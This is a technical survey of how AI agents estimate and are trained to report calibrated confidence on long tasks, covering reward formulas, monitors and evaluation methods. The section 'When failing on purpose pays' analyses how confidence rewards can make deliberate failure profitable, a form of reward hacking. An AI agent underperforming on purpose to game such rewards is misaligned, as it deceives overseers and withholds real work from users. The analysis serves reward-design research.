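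Over longer ranges, calibration depends on how a model produces its forecast. Some models predict a short stretch, add it to the data as if it had happened, and predict the next stretch from there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that all the models it tested this way were overconfident at long range, but less so when each stretch was longer. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that calibration error at the worst horizon rose from 0.13 on short tasks to 0.30 on long ones. Averaging over all horizons hides this increase.

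Forecasts over decades can remain reliable when there is enough historical data. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compared models of national birth rates. In countries where fertility started moderately low, the 80% intervals of BayesTFR, an established model, covered only about 63% of outcomes in the last five years of the forecast. In countries where it started at or above the level that keeps a population stable, the 80% intervals of all the models covered close to 80% of outcomes.

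An agent can combine a formula with its own judgement. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes its starting forecast from the history of the series, where a reliable history exists. The language model then reads each piece of evidence separately and rates how strongly it supports each outcome, and the method combines these ratings using Bayes' rule. Given the same evidence, the method did better on most measures than asking the model for a single overall forecast.

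The approach also suggests how to adjust forecasts for longer horizons. Suppose an event has a base rate of 20%, and a news report is four times as likely to appear if the event is coming than if it isn't. The report raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, so the forecast is 50%. If the forecast is for a year later, the same report might be only 1.2 times as likely, which gives 23%. An agent that treats news as weaker evidence about more distant dates will move back towards the base rate without a separate rule.

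### Errors in simulated plans

An agent can choose between plans by simulating them with a world model, a program or network that predicts the effects of actions. It predicts the situation its first action will lead to, then predicts the effect of the next action from that situation. Every prediction after the first therefore starts from a situation that may already be wrong.

How fast the errors grow depends on what the environment does to an existing error. If each prediction adds an error ε and each step multiplies the earlier error by L, the total after h steps is

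ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

Suppose ε is 1%. If the environment dampens errors (L = 0.8), the total levels off at 5%, much like the spread for the hotel. If errors persist unchanged (L = 1), the total reaches 20% after 20 steps. If errors grow (L = 1.2), it reaches 187% in the same number of steps. These totals assume the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way. Random errors would partly cancel, so with L = 1 their total would grow with the square root of h.

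Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, faced this problem before modern language models existed, and they usually handle it by keeping simulations short. In model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a method Janner and colleagues published in 2019, the program starts from situations it has actually been in and simulates only a few steps from each. A separate learned estimate covers the reward beyond those steps. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a bound on the gap between simulated and real reward that is proportional to both the number of simulated steps and the error per step. Cutting a simulation from 50 steps to 5 therefore cuts the bound to a tenth.

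MBPO also uses an ensemble, a group of world models trained separately on the same experience. The models agree where data are plentiful but tend to disagree where data are thin, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty. If five models' predictions of a robot's position are within a centimetre of each other after three steps but a metre apart after ten, the program shouldn't rely on the predictions for the tenth step. Agreement can be misleading, because models trained on the same data can share the same mistake. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues that MBPO's five models are too few for long simulations and uses 100.

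A model can also predict many steps at once, so that no prediction feeds into the next. *World Models* describes a case in which this improved performance on simulated walking and running tasks by 44% over a model that predicted one step at a time. *Beyond Accuracy* found a similar benefit from predicting longer stretches in its data-series forecasts.

### Language models as simulators

Language models can simulate structured environments well. *From Word to World* (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model to predict outcomes in text-based worlds and checked whether action sequences from the simulation also worked in the real environment. Consistency was 96% in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and 91% and 92% in two other structured worlds. It was only 56% in a more open-ended environment with search results, using an agent built on GPT-4o. Starting the simulation from real search results raised it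 to nearly 100%.

A model can learn that opening a fridge reveals what is inside, but it can't predict which ten products a shop's search page will list. An agent may therefore gain more from running one real search than from using a better simulator.

*PatchWorld* (2026) tested world models written as computer programs. Each program started from a real observation and then worked from its own predictions for up to five steps. After five steps, the best program scored 0.58 for overlap between the predicted and real text, and two earlier methods scored 0.57 and 0.51. Text overlap is a lenient measure, since "the door is locked" and "the door is open" share most of their words but lead to different plans. Five steps are also few compared with the hundreds of actions in a long agent run.

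### When replanning is enough

An agent can often avoid a long simulation by acting once, looking at the result and planning again. Errors then build up over only one step. In the example with L = 1, the agent would always choose its next action from a prediction that is 1% off instead of one that is 20% off. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this kind of return to observed evidence among the main remedies for long plans.

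This works if the agent can see the result of each action and easily undo mistakes, and if the best next action doesn't depend much on distant events. Debugging usually meets these conditions, because a failed test appears within seconds and the agent can undo the change. An agent that fixes a bug this way doesn't need to predict what the code will look like fifty edits later.

Replanning doesn't help someone who needs to know today whether a project will be finished by March, and it can't reverse a binding commitment. Suppose an agent is booking a flight for a meeting in three months. A refundable ticket costs £250 and a non-refundable one £150. If the meeting has probability p of going ahead, the refundable ticket costs £250 × p on average, so it is cheaper only when p is below 60%. If the agent estimates 80% when the true chance is 40%, it buys the non-refundable ticket and pays £50 more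 on average than it would have for the refundable one, and it can't recover the money by revising its estimate later.

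## Training agents to give confidence that fits the horizon

Developers can improve an agent's confidence estimates by rewarding accurate probabilities during training. They first have to choose whether the probability refers to the current step or to the final outcome. An agent repairing a large program might be 97% likely to pick a sensible next command and 30% likely to complete the repair. Lin and colleagues proved that calibrated step confidences don't guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole task, so an agent rewarded only for the accuracy of its step confidences may still misjudge its chance of finishing. A correct step is also hard to define when many different actions could lead to success.

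The usual reward for a stated probability comes from the Brier score. If an agent states confidence c, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it earns

1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose the agent's true chance of success is 0.3. If it states 0.8, it earns 0.96 when it succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, or 0.54 on average. If it states 0.3, it earns 0.79 on average, the highest average possible. In general, when the true chance is p and the agent states c, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², so a wrong estimate lowers the average reward by the square of its error.

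Some sensible-looking rewards lack this property. Under 1 − |c − Y|, the same agent would earn 0.58 on average by stating 0.3 and 0.70 by stating 0, so training would push its confidence toward 0 or 1.

Neither formula includes task length. An agent trained on outcomes becomes less confident on long tasks only if its training includes long tasks and it fails them more often than short ones.

### The single-answer version

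*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) for questions with one answer. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, reasons the answer might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the confidence.

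The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for ordinary training. The reward mattered much more than the instruction to list doubts. Giving the ordinary model that instruction lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the instruction.

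RLCR's ECE averaged 0.21 on six other sets of questions, seven times its value on HotpotQA. This was still better than the 0.40 before any training and the 0.46 after ordinary training.

### Labelling every step with the outcome

A model answering a question gives one answer to score, but an agent may act thirty times before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara handles this by labeling every step of a run with the run's final outcome. After each action, the agent states the probability that the whole run will succeed.

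In the online version, the agent learns from its own runs. It attempts each task six times per training round, and each run ends in success or failure. Every step then gets a score with two parts. The first compares the run's outcome with the average outcome of its group of six runs, and the second compares the step's confidence reward with the group's average reward.

Suppose two of the six runs succeed, and the average confidence reward is 0.70. Every step in a failed run gets 0 − 0.33 = −0.33 for the outcome. If the agent stated 80% confidence at one of these steps, it earned a confidence reward of 0.36, which is 0.34 below average, so the step's total score is −0.67. If it stated 30%, it earned 0.91, which is 0.21 above average, so the total is −0.12. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the agent learns to succeed and to state low confidence in runs that will fail.

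If all six runs fail, the outcome part is zero and only the confidence part remains. That part favours low confidence at every step, including the first, so the agent can learn to recognise, before it has tried anything, that it is likely to fail a task.

The offline version uses recorded runs. It cuts each recording into partial runs, labels them with the recorded outcome, and rewards the agent for stating accurate confidence and for choosing the recorded action. This takes less compute, but the agent never sees the consequences of its own choices. Each game also has only one recorded run, so the agent can't learn from the data why one attempt at a game succeeds where another fails.

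Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B offline in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop, although the WebShop figure is based on about 20 successful steps. In each environment, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step.

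The form of the reward hardly affected these rankings. In a WebShop comparison, six reward formulas, including the absolute-error formula that pushes confidence to the extremes, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so the formulas could still differ in calibration.

### How much of the improvement is the base rate

Online training in ALFWorld cut ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

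Much of this improvement came from lower average confidence, which fell from 48% before training to between 8% and 16% afterwards. Failed runs last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that always stated that rate would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.05, and the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents did slightly better than such a constant over the first three steps, where about 20% of steps belonged to successful runs.

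The reward also explains why some versions stayed overconfident. Two of the four included a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) to keep the agent from always stating 0% or 100%. With this bonus added to the Brier reward, the best number to state is no longer p but

c = (2p + 0.4) / 2.8

With this bonus, an agent that is certain to fail gets the most reward by stating 14%, and one certain to succeed by stating 86%. The two versions trained with it ended with an average confidence of 16% and an ECE of 0.11 to 0.12. The other two versions instead had a bonus for differing from the group's average confidence, and they ended with an average confidence of about 8% and an ECE of 0.05. The first bonus does the most harm on tasks far beyond an agent's ability, because it rewards stating 14% when the true chance of success is close to zero.

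### Which tasks, or which attempts

Hathidara uses four comparisons to separate three signals that can raise AUROC: task difficulty, attempt quality and position in the run. The table gives the ALFWorld results, with the range across the four versions of the reward.

| Comparison | What it measures | Steps | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: any step of a success against any step of a failure | All three signals together | First three | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
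| Between tasks: each task's average confidence replaces its individual values | Task difficulty | First three | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within a task: successful against failed attempts at the same task | Quality of the attempt, and position in the run | First three | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Within a task at the same step number | Quality of the attempt only | All | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

The agent mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. At the first step, pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while the within-task score stayed at chance. In a separate test of 64 tasks, an untrained agent that always gave its most likely response stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of every task. Training taught it to tell those tasks apart before it received any feedback.

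Before the experiment, Hathidara chose the within-task score for the first three steps as the main test, and no version of the reward significantly improved it. That test was weak because only 20 of the 128 tasks had both successes and failures before training. In TextWorld, the early within-task score improved, but a control experiment couldn't show whether the confidence reward caused the improvement.

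The offline results need a similar correction. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, though not in WebShop, step number and output length alone predicted success better than the trained confidence did. When Hathidara removed what these two quantities could predict, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, whereas the untrained confidence was close to 0.5. The agent had therefore learned something beyond run length, though less than the pooled scores suggest.

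Pooled scores are misleading because almost all of their comparisons are between attempts at different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90, although it can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. In the paper's main datasets, more than 99.93% of the comparisons were between attempts at different tasks.

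Hathidara suggests that recognising good attempts will require training that contrasts attempts at the same task. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on coding agents in *Continue or Restart?*, using a dataset of 147,002 runs. They trained one predictor only on differences between successful and failed attempts at the same task, but 20,000 tokens into a run, it ranked those attempts no better than chance. A small language model fine-tuned to predict failure did no better, with a within-task AUROC of 0.50 (interval 0.48 to 0.51). By that point in the largest dataset, 88% of the agents had run tests and 33% had edited code.

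Early in a run, there may be little to distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. If two attempts look equally promising after 20,000 tokens and only chance later separates them, the agent should be equally confident in both. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found stronger signals later in runs. In the coding data, attempts at the same task usually had the same outcome, so an agent that recognises hard tasks before it starts has most of the information it could have at that point. A person needs the same information when deciding what to delegate.

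### A small model fitted to finished runs

Retraining an agent is expensive, and users of commercial models can't do it. But they can fit a separate model that converts signs of uncertainty in a run into a probability of success. SAUP and UProp combine uncertainty across steps into a score. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduces Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which instead learns a probability directly from past outcomes.

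HTC computes 48 features of a run from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Some describe how confidence changed between steps or varied within them. Others describe the first and last steps, or the run as a whole, including the number of steps. A logistic model gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. One version keeps all 48 features, and another drops those that add little.

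On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the reduced version had an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the agent's stated confidence. It lowered ECE from 0.45 to 0.10 on GPQA, which has much harder science questions, and from 0.66 to 0.03 on Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam was only 0.64, so it was much better at correcting the agent's average confidence than at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

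HTC needs little data. In tests on SimpleQA with 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks that read the whole sequence of probabilities. This helps with long tasks, where even a hundred finished runs may be hard to collect. However, HTC works only on finished runs.

The fitted weights don't always transfer between tasks. The table shows the reduced version's ECE when fitted on runs from the target tasks and when fitted on runs from other tasks.

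| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE if fitted on the target tasks | ECE after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | MATH500 (maths problems) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Seven datasets together | GAIA (tasks needing planning and tools) | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Fitting HTC on seven datasets gave the lowest ECE on GAIA, but its Brier score there was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The version fitted on GAIA ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.65 for the seven-dataset version.

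### Continuing runs from the middle

A recorded run gives only one outcome for each intermediate state. Developers can better estimate the chance of success from a state by restoring it, letting the agent continue several times, and measuring how often it succeeds. They can then train a model to predict this success rate for new states. In reinforcement learning, such a prediction is called a value estimate, and a model that scores individual steps is called a process reward model.

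A success rate measured from eight continuations is only a rough estimate. If the true chance is 30%, the measured rate will typically fall between about 14% and 46%. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore trains its model to predict a distribution over possible success rates. A wide distribution means the predicted chance of success is uncertain, while a narrow one around 50% means fairly high confidence that the odds are even.

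The time needed for labelling also grows quickly with run length. Continuing a 30-step run eight times from every step could take about 3,500 further steps. *ProAct* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model takes three to six seconds per step, so labelling this one run would take three to six hours if the steps ran one after another. A 300-step run would need about 359,000 further steps, which would take 12 to 25 days. *ProAct* instead uses random actions for the continuations, which is fast but estimates how likely an agent acting at random is to succeed.

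Developers can introduce a further error when they turn the continuations into a label. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rule that labels an action 1 if any continuation succeeds. If each of eight continuations has a 30% chance of success, at least one succeeds 94% of the time. A model trained on those labels would learn to predict 94% instead of 30%. Its predictions may still help an agent choose between actions, but they are far too high to use as confidence.

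Xi and colleagues avoid the extra continuations with temporal-difference learning, which trains the estimate at each step towards the estimates at later steps, and the last estimate towards the actual outcome. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of success before a test and 80% after the test passes. Training then slightly raises its estimate for situations like the one before the test. When tests fail, training lowers that estimate. Over many runs, the estimate before the test should settle at the average of the estimates after it, as the rule against predictable drift requires. But errors in the later estimates also pass back to the earlier ones.

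Value estimates also apply only to the agent that produced the continuations. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) distinguishes error in the prediction itself from error caused by applying it to a different model. If an old agent finishes from a given state 30% of the time and its replacement 70%, a perfect estimate for the old agent is 40 percentage points too low for the new one.

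### Corrections that take length into account

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) recalibrated existing process reward models, which tended to overestimate the chance of solving maths problems. They continued partial solutions to 500 problems from the MATH dataset and trained the models' final layer to predict how often the continuations succeeded. The retrained models take the question and the solution so far as input, so the correction can vary with the kind of question and how far the solution has progressed.

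Park and colleagues then tested it on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, ECE fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Standard corrections that adjust every score by the same rule generally did worse on AIME. They can also leave errors late in a run even when they remove the average error. For a model that solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, ECE fell to 0.004, but always stating 0% confidence would have done about as well.

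A correction for agents could take task length as an input directly:

log-odds(corrected) = log-odds(stated) + a + d × log₂(task length / 30 minutes)

In the earlier slope example, the agent averaged 77% confidence on half-hour tasks and succeeded on 80% of them, but averaged 70% confidence on eight-hour tasks and succeeded on only 20%. With a = 0.18 and d = −0.60, the formula corrects 77% at half an hour to 80%, and 70% at eight hours to 20%. The corrected figures still reflect the agent's information about each task. If the agent states 90% for one two-hour task and 60% for another, the formula corrects these to 76% and 35%.

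HTC uses the number of steps, and Park and colleagues' method can use the position in a solution, but neither uses human task length. The number of steps also isn't known before the run.

### Training agents to decline or stop

An agent can also learn to decline tasks when its confidence is low. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and declining earns r, the agent should decline whenever its chance of success is below r. With r = 0.5, it should decline a task whether its chance of success is 40% or 2%. The agent therefore learns from this reward whether its chance is above or below r, but not how to estimate the chance itself.

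A fixed r can also stop an agent from improving on long tasks. If the agent completes 20% of them and declining earns 0.3, it will learn to decline them all and get no more practice. The paper on *UCPO*, a training method for models that may express uncertainty, attributes reward hacking and overconfidence to badly balanced rewards. UCPO adjusts the reward for expressing uncertainty during training, according to the model's progress and the problem's difficulty. Its published tests cover mathematical reasoning and general tasks, not long agent runs.

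Other methods leave the agent unchanged and train a monitor to stop it. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the step count and the three latest actions with their results. In training, every excerpt from a failed run gets the label "abort", even if nothing had gone wrong yet. The monitor's abort score can still estimate the chance that a run will fail. If 40% of similar excerpts come from failed runs, a monitor trained on enough of them should give such excerpts an abort score of about 40%.

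A monitor can also let a run continue when the evidence is unclear. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes one that ends a run early only if it predicts success or failure with more than 90% confidence. On τ²-bench, the customer-service tasks, it ended 45% of runs early, which saved 20% of all steps, and its predictions were right 84% of the time. On a set of function-calling tasks, it ended 37% of runs early, which saved 16% of steps, and its predictions were right 90% of the time. A calibrated monitor would be right more than 90% of the time at that threshold, so this one was overconfident on τ²-bench.

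Stopping a run early helps only if the monitor can distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that this requires a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs under a limit on total tokens and compared stopping and restarting with letting each run continue. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 combinations of limit and threshold. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, an agent that restarts after 20,000 has only 55,000 left and must explore the code again.

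The trained monitor beat random restarts by up to 1.98 percentage points. Almost all of that gain came from not restarting easy tasks, which an estimate made before the run could also have identified.

### When failing on purpose pays

Rewarding both success and accurate confidence can make deliberate failure profitable. Suppose an agent earns

Y + w(1 − (c − Y)²)

where w is the weight on confidence. If it has a 20% chance of success, states 20% and w = 2, it earns 0.2 + 2 × 0.84 = 1.88 on average. If it instead makes sure that it fails and states 0%, it earns exactly 2.

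An agent that succeeds with probability p and reports p honestly earns p + w(1 − p(1 − p)) on average, where w is the weight on the confidence score. An agent that fails on purpose and reports zero confidence earns w, which is more whenever p is below 1 − 1/w. With w = 2, deliberate failure earns more on every task where the agent has less than a 50% chance of success, which includes most tasks beyond its 50% time horizon. With w at most 1, deliberate failure never earns more. Damani and colleagues prove this for RLCR, which uses w = 1. They also show that no weight is safe for the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, because its penalty for a confident mistake is unlimited.

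Even w = 1 gives an agent little reason to improve on very hard tasks. The average reward is then 1 + p², so raising the chance of success from 2% to 5% raises the average reward by only 0.002. The same improvement would add 0.03 if only success were rewarded, and 0.016 with w = 0.5. Developers who train agents on long tasks therefore have reason to set w well below 1.

Rewarding confidence at every step creates another problem if developers add the rewards up over the run. Suppose success earns 1 point at the end and the confidence reward has a weight of 0.1 at each step. The total confidence weight is 0.5 over 5 steps, which is safe, but 3 over 30 steps. If the agent has a 20% chance of success and learns nothing until the end, trying and reporting 20% confidence throughout the 30 steps earns an average of 0.2 + 3 × 0.84 = 2.72, while failing on purpose and predicting it earns 3. A weight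 that is safe on short tasks can therefore reward deliberate failure on long ones. Because the confidence reward is never negative, the agent could also earn more by making its runs longer. Averaging the confidence reward over the steps prevents both problems. Hathidara's method instead adds the outcome to the score of every step, so the balance between outcome and confidence doesn't depend on run length.

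### From short tasks to longer ones

None of these studies trained confidence on short tasks and then tested it on longer versions of the same tasks. Hathidara's online runs stopped after 30 steps in both training and testing. RLCR's calibration got worse on new question sets, and HTC's fitted weights failed on some new datasets. But those tests changed the subject and difficulty, and length was at most one of several differences. Encouragingly, Park and colleagues' correction carried over from MATH to the harder AIME problems, but both involve written solutions rather than agent runs.

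Training on short tasks may not teach an agent to lower its confidence enough on long ones. Suppose an agent has a 10-hour horizon and a log-logistic success curve with b = 1, and it trains on equal numbers of 15-minute and 1-hour tasks. It completes 97.6% of the 15-minute tasks and 90.9% of the 1-hour tasks. If it states these probabilities exactly, its average Brier reward is only 0.001 higher than if it always states 94%, so training would barely favor the more accurate strategy. On a 40-hour task, however, the true chance of success is 20%, so an agent that always states 94% is overconfident by 74 percentage points.

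If the training tasks instead take 15 minutes and 10 hours, the success rates are 97.6% and 50%, and always stating the average reduces the expected reward by 0.057, about fifty times as much as before. Adding long tasks to the training set therefore gives the agent a much stronger incentive to learn how length affects its chances. Even a few could help, because the agent loses 0.88 of a possible reward of 1 each time it states 94% and fails.

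## How to check that confidence is right at long horizons

An agent's confidence can be accurate on one-hour tasks and badly wrong on forty-hour ones, so evaluators have to test it on long tasks, however the agent was trained. They do this by recording the agent's estimates during each task and comparing them with the result. The method is simple, but the data is limited because long tasks are scarce and each run contains many estimates but only one outcome.

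### The procedure

The first step is to set the checkpoints, before looking at any of the agent's estimates. For an agent with a budget of 200 steps, they might fall just before its first action and at steps 10, 50, 100 and 150. They should be step numbers, not fractions of the finished run.

Evaluators can record the agent's stated probability that the whole run will succeed at each checkpoint. They should let every run continue to its natural end, because if the agent stops whenever its confidence falls below 30%, they can't learn whether those runs would have succeeded.

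The next step is to grade the result of each run. Lin and colleagues point out that final outcomes are enough for this check. Labels for individual steps are needed only to check confidence in those steps.

The final step is to report the signed gap (mean stated probability minus success rate) for each checkpoint and each band of task lengths, along with the number of runs. Both splits are needed because the runs that reach step 150 are mostly runs of long tasks. Suppose the gap at step 150 is +0.30. If it was already +0.30 for the same runs before the first action, the agent misjudged those tasks from the start. If it was zero, the agent failed to lower its confidence when it should have.

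### Why one pooled score misleads

Lin and colleagues define a score for confidence during runs, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It pairs the confidence at every checkpoint with the final outcome of that run, sorts the pairs into bins of similar confidence, and computes

TC-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of checkpoints in bin b and n is the total. This is the ordinary ECE applied to checkpoints instead of answers.

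Errors at different stages of a run can cancel within a bin. Suppose an agent states 60% confidence at 100 early checkpoints, where 75% of the runs succeed, and at 100 late ones, where 45% succeed. The bin's overall success rate is 60%, so the bin adds nothing to the score, even though the agent's confidence is 15 percentage points too low at the early checkpoints and 15 points too high at the late ones.

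Something similar happened when Qwen2.5-32B looked up articles to answer 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps. Across the 954 checkpoints, TC-ECE was 0.125 (interval 0.102 to 0.165), which looks like a moderate error, but the gaps at each step (rounded here) look quite different.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean stated chance | Success rate | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration |
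|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 | +0.41 |

The signed gap averages only about +0.01 over all checkpoints because the model was underconfident at the start and far too confident at the end, and these errors nearly cancel.

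Lin and colleagues then recalibrated the estimates with a single rising curve that replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed near that level. The pooled score dropped to 0.028, which would normally count as excellent calibration, but the gap at step 6 grew from +0.32 to +0.41. The curve adjusts each estimate using only the stated probability, which averaged about 49% at step 1 and 45% at step 6, when the success rates were 66% and 13%. No single curve can raise the first estimate and lower the second. This failure barely affects the pooled score because only 99 of the 954 checkpoints come after step 3.

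Lin and colleagues also suggest reporting the ECE at the worst step, counting only steps with at least 30 runs because binned scores are unreliable in small groups. That rule removes steps 5 and 6, which have the largest gaps. A signed gap can be estimated from fewer runs. Step 6 has 15 runs, which gives its success rate a standard error of about 9 points, much smaller than the 32-point gap. It is therefore better to report small groups with their run counts than to drop them.

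Confidence can be calibrated at every step and still fail to distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that won't. In ALFWorld, recalibration cut Llama-3.1-8B's TC-ECE from 0.650 to below 0.001, but only by moving nearly every estimate to 11%, the success rate across checkpoints. The estimates' AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing. A report should therefore include the Brier score and AUROC as well as the calibration gaps.

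### Guarding against false conclusions

Evaluations should compare an agent's confidence with a predictor that uses only the step number, because an estimate that can't beat this predictor gives a user little information beyond the step count. On the HotpotQA questions, the step-number predictor had a calibration error (TC-ECE) of 0.046, against 0.125 for the model. The model's estimates ranked runs slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.591 against 0.562, but neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs much better than the agents' confidence did.

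The comparison is fair only if the simple predictor isn't given the run's final length, which partly reveals the outcome. Of the runs that ended after three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with 13% of those that used all six. When Lin and colleagues gave the predictor the final length, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645, but nobody watching a run at step 2 would know that length. The same information leaks whenever an evaluation groups estimates by their position in the finished run.

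Counting every checkpoint as a separate result makes error margins too small, because all the checkpoints in a run share one outcome. Twenty runs with 50 checkpoints each give 1,000 pairs of confidence and outcome, but only 20 independent results. Treating the pairs as independent would give a 50% success rate a margin of about 3 percentage points, when the real margin is about 22. The usual remedy is to draw whole runs at random with replacement, recompute the score each time, and see how much it varies. If the agent attempted each task several times, whole tasks should be drawn instead, with all their runs.

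Any recalibration also has to be repeated in every draw. Lin and colleagues found that doing this widened the interval around their recalibrated score of 0.028 from 0.018–0.076 to 0.017–0.133, so a score that looked excellent could easily have been luck.

Small groups can also make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. If a forecaster correctly states 50% for ten runs, the observed success rate will be off by 12 points on average, by chance. Taking the worst of several small groups makes the apparent error larger. Lin and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a forecaster that was calibrated at every step, with the same number of runs and checkpoints as in the real data. Its ECE at the worst step was typically 2.2 times its pooled ECE, with a normal range of 1.1 to 5.0. The model's ratio was 2.3, which is no evidence that calibration changed during the run. After recalibration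 the ratio was 9.3, well outside the normal range.

The signed gaps did show the change, with the late gap exceeding the early one by 0.381 (interval 0.248 to 0.505). Testers should choose a comparison like this in advance, because five checkpoints and five bands of task length produce 25 gaps, and on average about one of them will look significant even if the agent is perfectly calibrated.

### How many long tasks are enough

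If an agent succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error on that share is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest at p = 0.5, which is where an agent at its 50% time horizon will be.

| Independent tasks | Margin on a 50% success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±44 points |
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 31 | ±18 points |
| 96 | ±10 points |
| 384 | ±5 points |

METR's suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Even if they were all equally informative, they could be enough to detect overconfidence of 30 percentage points, but not 10. Five tasks would provide very little evidence. The formula is rough for so few, but an exact calculation leads to a similar conclusion, since an agent that completes all five could still have a true success rate as low as 48%.

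Timing people once on each of 96 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,840 hours of work, about two years for one person, and would cover only one band of task lengths.

Checking an agent's confidence takes fewer tasks if the agent can tell which ones it will solve. Suppose it is certain to solve a third of the tasks, certain to fail another third, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, much as METR found for GPT-5 near its horizon. If the agent correctly states 100%, 0% and 50%, only the 50% tasks add randomness to the signed gap. About 32 tasks in total would be enough to measure the gap to within 10 points.

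### Making a few long tasks go further

**Repeated runs** help less than they seem to. In the same example, two-thirds of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, and repeats can't reduce it. If ρ is that share and each of K tasks has m runs, the runs are worth

K × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. Five tasks with six runs each are worth about seven, which cuts the margin from 44 points to 37. Even unlimited repeats would leave it at 36. Repeats are still necessary for checking whether the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. As in Zhao's analysis, they also have to be independent once the task is fixed.

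**Testing each task at several lengths** removes much of the noise, because each task serves as its own comparison. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, Qwen3-8B did worse on the first 24 steps in 65 chains, and better in 17, when those steps were part of a longer task. If length made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million experiments. Testers could use such pairs to check confidence as well. The model's accuracy on those steps was 15 points lower in the longer task, so its confidence in them should have been 15 points lower too. This design requires testers to shorten a task without changing its beginning, which is easy with arithmetic but hard with a research project.

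Graded checkpoints show where runs go wrong, but they don't make the overall success rate more precise. If 80 of 100 runs pass the first stage and 60 of those pass the second, multiplying the two rates gives 80% × 75% = 60%, the same as the share of runs that passed both. A grader learns more by starting some runs at the second stage, with the first already completed correctly. However, the second stage may be easier after a fresh start, as it was for Qwen3-8B.

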